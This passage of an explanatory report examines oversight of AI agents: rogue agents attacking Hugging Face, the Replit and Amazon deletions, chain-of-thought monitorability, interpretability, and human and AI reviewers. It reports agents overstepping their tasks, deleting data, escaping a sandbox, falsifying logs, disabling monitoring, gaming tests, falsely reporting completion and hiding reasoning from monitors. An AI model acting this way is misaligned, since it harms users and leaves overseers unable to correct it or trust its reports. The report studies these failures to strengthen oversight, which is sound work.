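Records can also help courts and regulators hold a company responsible. California's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The state also alleges that the company told its investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it. If companies that disclose more incidents face more lawsuits, some may decide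 to disclose less unless the law requires them to report.

### Three other incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. He was following the session and discovered the deletion soon afterwards, but the agent had been able to carry it out without his approval. He recovered the data by returning the database to an earlier state, although the agent had wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation prevents an agent working on a new version of a program from deleting live data, even if it ignores its instructions.

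The second case is disputed. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services product in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service in one region and that the cause was user error in configuring access controls. It said any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. On either account, the agent had permission to make the damaging change. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review before anyone could gain access to live systems, which puts a human decision before the action.

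California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If so, the access came after OpenAI's internal team observed disallowed internet use in May and before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Incident | What was visible, and when | What ended or limited the harm |
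|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The user found the deletion soon after it happened | Restoring an earlier state of the database |
| Amazon, December 2025 | The interruption itself | Restoring the service |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Warnings from late May; full transcripts during the attack | Many agents stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |

Nobody prevented the main harm in these three cases by reading the agent's record. But the cases are not a representative sample. When a monitor stops an agent before it does damage, there is usually no outage or lawsuit to report, so public incidents tend to be ones where monitoring failed or was absent. These three cases show that visible evidence can fail to prevent harm, but not how often it succeeds.

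### Would live monitoring have prevented the breach?

The best argument for transparency in the Hugging Face case is that the agents hid so little in their reasoning that a monitor would not have needed to infer a hidden motive from subtle clues. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

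OpenAI draws the same conclusion. It says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company makes this retrospective claim in a single sentence, without describing its method or reporting how many false alarms the system would have produced. It also improved its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so the system may still miss a different attack.

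The claim is still plausible, given how explicit the agents were. A day's warning would also have been long enough. On July 19, staff stopped the runs about five and a half hours after an alert, and at that speed an alert early on July 10 would have led them to act well before the breach on July 11. But the alert would have prevented the breach only if staff had been more willing to stop a run than they were on June 27.

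OpenAI's new procedure addresses this problem. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes after receiving one of the most serious alerts to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the run continued despite the uncertainty. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

Other safeguards might have worked without an alert. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software from its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than one percent of its earlier level. The company also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. These are again the developer's own tests, and the second used transcripts of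 attacks that had already happened.

On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Detection was much faster than in July, when the company took more than a week to notice the attack, but the agent still had time to act.

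Monitoring also depends on records that the agents have not altered. During the July incident, agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions to deceive the grader they expected. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, whereas Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they could not rule out subtler ones. According to Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

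## How much of an agent's reasoning can be seen?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face stated their intentions openly, but overseers can't count on this with every model or every task. A chain of thought is useful evidence about a model's computation, but the model computes far more than it writes, and the text may leave out the consideration that decided its answer.

### Why models write down some of their reasoning

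Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer produces text one token at a time, passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A result from a late layer cannot return to an early layer within the same pass. To work on that result further, the model has to write a token, which it reads as input to the next pass. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to go through the text at some point, much as a person multiplying two long numbers has to write down the intermediate results.

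*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for monitoring on this argument. The paper is a joint statement by about forty authors from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It distinguishes tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to, and monitoring is more dependable for the first kind. A sophisticated cyberattack would probably take a lot of planning, so some of the plan should appear in the text. But an agent that already has permission to delete a customer database can do so with one short command, and may write nothing first.

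Training also helps, because developers usually reward a reasoning model's final answer and not the text before it. The model is therefore under little direct pressure to make its reasoning look good, and may write down an intention that it would be penalised for revealing in its answer. Older chat models were under that pressure even when users prompted them to "think step by step", because developers had trained everything they wrote to look helpful and harmless.

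Neither argument guarantees that the written reasoning is complete. Even on a hard task, a model could write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. It could also come to use words in ways people cannot decode, although current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human text.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that its stated steps match the computation that produced the answer. Nobody can read that computation directly, so researchers look for signs of a mismatch. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and models could still reach the correct answer. An answer that stays the same after such changes probably did not depend on the stated reasoning.

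Researchers can also plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D." If the model switches to D and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this method, and Korbak and colleagues cite the results as part of their evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

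Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them, on standard benchmarks. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for its answer. Reasoning models were more faithful than others in this study, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier test of three reasoning models, but that test covered only one kind of hint.

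Monitorability, by contrast, requires only that a monitor can predict the agent's behavior. Guan, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If an agent reasons faithfully in French, for example, a monitor that can't read French can't use that reasoning.

A false explanation can also be useful to a monitor. Suppose the agent removing duplicate customers writes, "These email addresses look outdated, so I will clear them." Its real reason may be that blank fields also bring the count of duplicates to zero. But a monitor can still see from the sentence that the agent is about to erase data, and can stop it.

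Guan and colleagues argue that most practical purposes do not require faithfulness. That is right for blocking an action, because the monitor only has to detect what the agent is about to do. But an engineer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know why the agent cleared the fields, and a false reason could lead to the wrong fix.

### Testing what a monitor can detect

To test a monitor, researchers need to know what the agent did. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, and used three methods to determine what the agent had done.

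| Type of test | How the researchers establish the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the task and measure how the answers shift | Adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case |
| Process | Experts list the known routes to the correct answer | A physics problem that requires particular theorems |
| Outcome-property | The result itself reveals what the agent did | Passing the tests in a coding task that is impossible to do honestly |

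Here, a monitor's score is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model choosing among four options picks a particular one 25 percent of the time by chance, and 85 percent of the time when a hint points to it. The hint must therefore be responsible for at least 71 percent of the answers that match it ((0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85), and a monitor that flags this share gets a perfect detection score. But the model in the example follows the hint in 80 percent of all runs, which is 94 percent of the matching answers. A monitor could therefore miss a quarter of the real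 cases and still get a perfect score. This makes the scores better for comparing models than for estimating how much a monitor would miss.

Most of the models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the agent's actions and final answers, and a monitor given everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. In one impossible coding task, a model considered replacing the clock that timed its program and wrote that this was "arguably cheating". In another run, the model subverted the tests without mentioning it and told the user it had fixed the problem.

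Monitoring worked much less well in two tests. One used real anecdotes from an online forum to see whether a model judges a dispute differently when the user is a party to it. Monitors rarely recognised this kind of flattery from the reasoning, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitorability in this test as very low. In the other test, the agent's tools were broken or essential information was missing, and some agents falsely claimed to have finished the task. The researchers found lies that left no trace in the reasoning. In the other outcome-property tests, the only misses they found seemed to come from mislabelled cases.

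The false claims are consistent with the argument about working memory, because a model needs little reasoning to write "done". They also leave a serious gap in the oversight of agents, since a user who believes a false report has no reason to investigate.

### What could make reasoning harder to monitor

If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags cheating in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning rather than stop. Either change avoids the penalty, but a model that hides its cheating still earns the reward for passing tests. The monitor would then detect less cheating even though the model cheats as much as before.

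Korbak and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) as evidence that a monitor can catch more misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought than by watching actions alone. They also cite its warning that training the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful account of the model's decisions. Guan and colleagues later applied this kind of training pressure on purpose, and their evaluations detected the resulting loss of monitorability. Developers may therefore be able to notice such damage if they test for it.

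Training can also make an agent's reasoning harder to monitor indirectly. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable. Developers may also use a monitor to find tasks that reward cheating, repair those tasks and train again. Over many rounds, the remaining cheating could be the kind the monitor doesn't recognise. Penalising long reasoning to save computing costs also leaves the monitor with less to read.

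Showing the reasoning to the public could have the same effect. Users could report problems, but a company might then train its models to avoid embarrassing or legally risky thoughts, which would make the text less useful as evidence. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against publishing it. There is a reasonable argument for keeping the raw text from users if the developer's monitors and outside auditors can read it.

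More training does not always make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, though it warned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might differ.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this lack of control as reassuring for monitoring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. Six months later, a new model had largely overcome this limitation.

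OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this control in which each model had to solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When testers told Astra to think about anything except a history question, it described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

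An agent's ability to control its written reasoning is a warning sign, but it does not necessarily make the agent harder to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of test.

OpenAI attributes most of Astra's loss of monitorability to the model writing less. At the same reasoning setting, its chains of thought are much shorter than its predecessor's and more often empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap in monitorability closed as the chains got longer. In two tests, the gap persisted even at longer lengths. In one of them, a patient's own diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical case for the same conclusion, with no sign of the patient's influence.

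Some of the loss also came from wording. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had been more open about getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate concealment.

Astra's actions, however, were easier to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint. In another, testers asked both models to smuggle confidential figures into a document, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. It usually put the figures in conspicuous coded comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions. Even so, monitors that could see both actions and reasoning generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

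Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning may matter more in the long run. OpenAI cites evaluations by AISI suggesting that the length of task the model can manage this way has grown about tenfold. If models need to write down less of their reasoning, fewer dangerous tasks will force them to reveal a plan. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text.

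The cause of the increase in control is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before each token. Several safety experts told the magazine they were worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until models' reasoning was completely opaque.

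OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but a less monitorable model may get fewer flags partly because the monitor misses more. That is a greater concern for subtle failures than for blatant acts such as deleting cloud data, which OpenAI expects a monitor to recognise from the actions alone. If an agent does poor work on safety research, for example, its actions may look the same whether it made an honest mistake or underperformed on purpose.

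### What interpretability recovers

Interpretability tools examine a model's internal state, so they might reveal reasoning that is missing from the chain of thought. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the simplest of these tools, which he called boring but effective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple changes to the model's internal state worked better than more complex methods.

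A more ambitious tool, the sparse autoencoder, tries to list everything present in the internal state at one point in the model. It rewrites that state as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

*x* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *ε*

Here *x* is the model's internal state, each *d* is a feature such as "Texas", each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *ε* is the part of *x* that the dictionary fails to reproduce. *ε* may be noise, or it may contain information that the model uses. Researchers also label each feature by looking at examples that activate it, so the label may be slightly wrong or omit something that the feature's exact strength conveys.

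Estimates of how much these methods explain are rough and low, and neither of the two given here comes from measuring a whole model. Anthropic's 30 million features would be about 3 percent of the billion concepts Amodei thought a model might contain. One commenter on a 2025 post by Nanda knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny part of a model it covered.

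### Is an imperfect check still worth having?

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests can provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive models. Interpretability falls short because models store many concepts in overlapping patterns, the tools that separate them make errors, and researchers have no independent record of a model's real thoughts to check the results against. Nanda had once accepted the common argument that only interpretability can be highly reliable, because a deceptive model can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal computation.

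Nanda's most serious objection is that an auditor who finds no mechanism for deception may simply have missed one, even though finding one would be definite evidence. He asks whether understanding 90, 99 or even 99.99 percent of a model would be enough to rule one out. If a model contained a billion concepts, an auditor who understood 99.9 percent of them would still have a million left to examine.

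To get around the problem, one commenter suggested running only the 99.9 percent of the model that people understand and leaving out the rest, along with any deception it contains. This would work only if the explanation were good enough to replace the model. Another commenter doubted that, because features with slightly wrong labels could carry information unnoticed, and because a very large number of individually sensible rules might combine into something nobody expected.

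Nanda still thinks interpretability can help by supplying a "de-correlated signal", meaning one that tends to fail in different cases from other methods. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20 percent of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 50 percent. If their failures are independent, only 10 percent of dangerous actions get past both (0.2 × 0.5). If the probe misses every action that the monitor misses, the figure stays at 20 percent.

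There are good reasons to expect internal tools to be somewhat independent of what a model writes. A probe can still work when the chain of thought is empty, as Astra's sometimes is. Another commenter pointed out that companies work hard to make their models sound friendly but do very little to shape the internals, which may therefore be more reliable evidence. But the audit experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues suggest the independence is limited, since internal tools did not help with the models that were hardest to audit.

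The reply therefore shows why the tools shouldn't be abandoned, but it does not answer Nanda's main point. Although a weak, partly independent check can catch failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, a scan that finds nothing wrong does not justify giving an agent dangerous permissions.

### Recovering more of the reasoning

One way developers can already see more of a model's reasoning is to have it write longer chains of thought, which are easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a company could often replace a large model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller one on a higher setting, and get much better monitorability with a small loss of ability. They call this loss, together with the larger computing bill, a "monitorability tax".

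Another way to see more of a model's reasoning is to ask follow-up questions. The researchers asked models whether they had used a hint or done anything "sketchy", for example, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Detection improved, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the reasoning evidently revealed more than what the model told the user. Using the method only in suspicious cases would limit the extra computation, but the results are preliminary.

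*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes training methods that make models mention the influences on their answers. Such training must not teach models to write text that merely satisfies the monitor. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal state directly. It has released datasets and code from its evaluations so that other developers can report comparable results.

The company admits to "real uncertainty" about whether such efforts will keep pace with more capable models. Even so, the gaps in visible reasoning are practical limits, because a developer can record every number its model computes, even when the chain of thought is empty. Better tools could make more of those numbers understandable to an overseer.

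## Can overseers read the record and act in time?

Even if better tools closed those gaps and gave overseers full transparency, overseers would still need time to act on the record, and the agent would keep working in the meantime.

### The timing condition

Oversight can avert a harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

Here *t*(harm) is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and when the damage becomes irreversible. The other terms are the times overseers need to notice the sign, decide that it calls for action, and halt the agent.

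An agent that deletes several hundred customer records in a minute leaves overseers almost no time to act, whereas one that makes biased hiring decisions may leave them months. The slowest step in the response also varies. In the escape that OpenAI reported in September, stopping the run took the longest, so faster detection would hardly have helped. Even with enough time, overseers may not act, as the unheeded alert of June 27 showed.

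Engineers can also make *t*(harm) longer, for example by keeping backups so that the owner of a deleted database can restore it. If the agent has to wait for approval before it acts, the harm can't begin until somebody decides, so the condition always holds. Safety then depends on how many decisions people have to make and how good those decisions are.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It raises 9.5 true alarms a day on average (0.95 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990). Fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 1,010 alarms are true. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take about 84 hours a day, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts.

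Harmful actions are so rare here that even a monitor that very rarely flags harmless ones would produce about a hundred false alarms for every true one. For half of its alarms to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 105,000. The work would also be discouraging. Dismissing every alarm unread would be right 99 percent of the time, and a reviewer who handled 96 alarms in a shift would find, on average, less than one real problem.

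One remedy is to review in tiers, with a quick monitor reading everything and a more careful one rereading whatever the first flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system, in which an AI reviewer approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so that the user doesn't have to. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length only about actions it would block. On 10,000 real actions, the quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions the reviewer missed, from 6.6 to 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its user's wishes.

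Another remedy is to monitor fewer actions. Suppose the monitor checks only certain kinds of action, such as deletions and payments, which make up 2 percent of the company's agent actions but include nine of the ten harmful ones. Suppose also that a second monitor would dismiss 95 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the true ones.

| Arrangement | Alarms a day | Share that are true | Review time a day | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 |
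|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, all actions | 1,010 | 0.9% | 84 hours | 9.5 |
| Second monitor added | 59 | 15% | 4.9 hours | 8.6 |
| One monitor, riskiest 2% of actions | 29 | 30% | 2.4 hours | 8.6 |
| Both changes | 9 | 89% | 43 minutes | 7.7 |

Either change makes the work manageable for one person. With both, however, the company misses more than two harmful actions a day, up from one every two days. Companies may accept this because people stop using a monitor that interrupts them too often. OpenAI accepted that its automated code reviewer would miss somewhat more problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, because users bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

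The table also assumes that the person reviewing the alarms recognises every true one, a far higher rate than experiments on human reviewers support.

### Do people catch errors they can see?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some could see the formula behind them.

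Seeing the formula helped participants anticipate the model's predictions, at least when the model used only two features of the apartment. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. But participants who could see the formula, including the figure that caused the mistake, corrected this price less than those who couldn't.

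The researchers attribute this to information overload. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments, but not in the one where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the last experiment, it essentially disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. Transparency did help the researchers, who had time to look for weaknesses and used the formula to work out which apartments would mislead the model, but it did not help participants estimate prices.

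Explanations can have a similar effect. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies favouring explanations had used AI systems much more accurate than people, so participants could improve simply by agreeing with the AI more often. They therefore recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as a person: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

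On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. When people saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence, they reached 89 percent, better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they reached 88 percent, which was not a significant difference. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call the tendency to accept a system's mistaken suggestions automation bias, and it leads to over-reliance. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.

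Both studies tested members of the public on short tasks, so a professional reading an agent's trace might do better. But the trace would be much harder to read than a beer review. In both studies, people benefited from a brief signal about when to be careful, such as a confidence score or a warning, but gained little or nothing from more detail about how the system had reached its answer.

### Approval fatigue

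Coding agents often ask their users for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. The company uses the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without paying close attention. Users start 25 percent of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

Careful users could still approve 97 percent of requests, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI reports that its AI reviewer, which does not get tired, approved 99.1 percent of the requests it received in a sample of internal traffic from March 2026. Claude Code's users also reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. These rejections show that users read some of what they are asked to approve, but they do not measure how well users spot danger, since users may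 reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

A better test presents people with a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6 percent). Auto mode's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The AI reviewer allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

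The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may arise because people who click quickly also get through more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, and might have taken more care if they had been. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support making auto mode the default. Even with these doubts, the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for routine approval to look like a dependable safeguard.

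### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Specialists with more time face different problems. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh followed biologists and computer scientists as they tested how well agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work. This worked because the reviewers knew how the laboratory analyses flies, and because nothing depended on the result in the meantime.

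The lead researcher relied on a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs to check work in progress. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. He could check the graph at a glance, without reading the agent's log, but it can't reveal every error. For example, some programming languages number the first item in a list zero and others number it one. If an agent overlooks this difference when it moves data between them, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph still looks plausible.

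The team also considered preventing mistakes by giving the agent fuller instructions. With a short prompt, the agent had to choose much of the method itself and did slightly worse. A detailed prompt cost more to run and required the team to anticipate the difficulties and do some of the agent's thinking for it. They worried that this amounted to supplying the answer in a test of the agent's ability.

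Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need to understand the system, see what it is doing and have some control over it before they can usefully intervene. In their view, developers concentrate on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, because these are easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work. In one of their examples, a group of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read the exchange once.

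### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The decline that Anthropic measured occurred within a single session, and a break might reverse it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a slower loss of skill. A programmer who approves an agent's code all day writes less of her own and gradually becomes worse at recognising bad code. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared for the rare emergency that the machine can't handle.

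Mitchell and colleagues add that agents may adapt to tired overseers. Developers often use people's approval to measure success when training and evaluating models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing that way, which makes their mistakes harder to notice. This would be a form of reward hacking in which the reviewer's approval is the flawed measure.

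The evidence for lasting loss of skill among people who oversee agents is still indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users and developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention. They acknowledge the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent requests authority to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the user must keep in mind.

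They partly agree that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that people need attention and expertise to use them. They therefore recommend changes to the work as well as the software:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Agents present related actions together for review in one batch.
- Reviewers rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
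- Managers plant known errors in the agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them.

The experiments with apartment prices give some support to the first of these measures, since seeing the formula did not worsen the performance of participants who had already made their own estimates. A company could use planted errors to measure how many bad actions its reviewers let through, which it can't learn from a log of approvals. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use the results to judge staff.

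### Laws that require an overseer

Many laws assume that human oversight works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on algorithms that help officials make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Green found that, according to most research, people cannot reliably do the checking that such policies require.

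He argues that a requirement for human oversight can therefore do harm. It makes a faulty system look acceptable, and the official who approved a decision takes the blame for a mistake that the system's makers and buyers could have prevented. He proposes instead that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

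Green wrote about algorithms that make recommendations, but his demand for evidence applies at least as well to agents, which act much faster. A company that relies on human approval could measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch. If they caught close to 13.6 percent, the approval step would be a poor reason to give an agent dangerous permissions.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI reviewers are the most promising remedy for the slowness and fatigue of human reviewers. They can read every action before it takes effect, which satisfies the timing condition, and in Anthropic's test their performance did not decline over a session. Their false alarms are also less disruptive. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry and requires no human review. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4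 percent, a million harmless actions a day would produce 4,000 retries, which is tolerable, whereas a human reviewer would need 333 hours to check those 4,000 actions at five minutes each.

Anthropic says auto mode has prevented serious mistakes at the company. In one case, its agent tried to stop processes in bulk across about two thousand groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The company also examined user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

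An AI reviewer also needs the power to stop the agent. Anthropic's reviewer can block single actions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software halts the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the run if no user is present. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar limit for its coding agent, Codex. A user can overrule the reviewer, but only for one specific action and one retry, which the reviewer checks again. This keeps a hurried user from accidentally approving a whole class of actions.

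People still have to handle the cases that reach them. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its credentials or make it redo the work, and give those people the time and expertise to do so. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with its experiment, since an expert examining one important change is better placed to judge it than a tester who has just clicked through 50 routine requests.

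### Can the reviewer be trusted?

The error rate of an AI reviewer depends heavily on the test. Published figures for auto mode range from very good to very poor.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
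| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests in an independent test | 81% |

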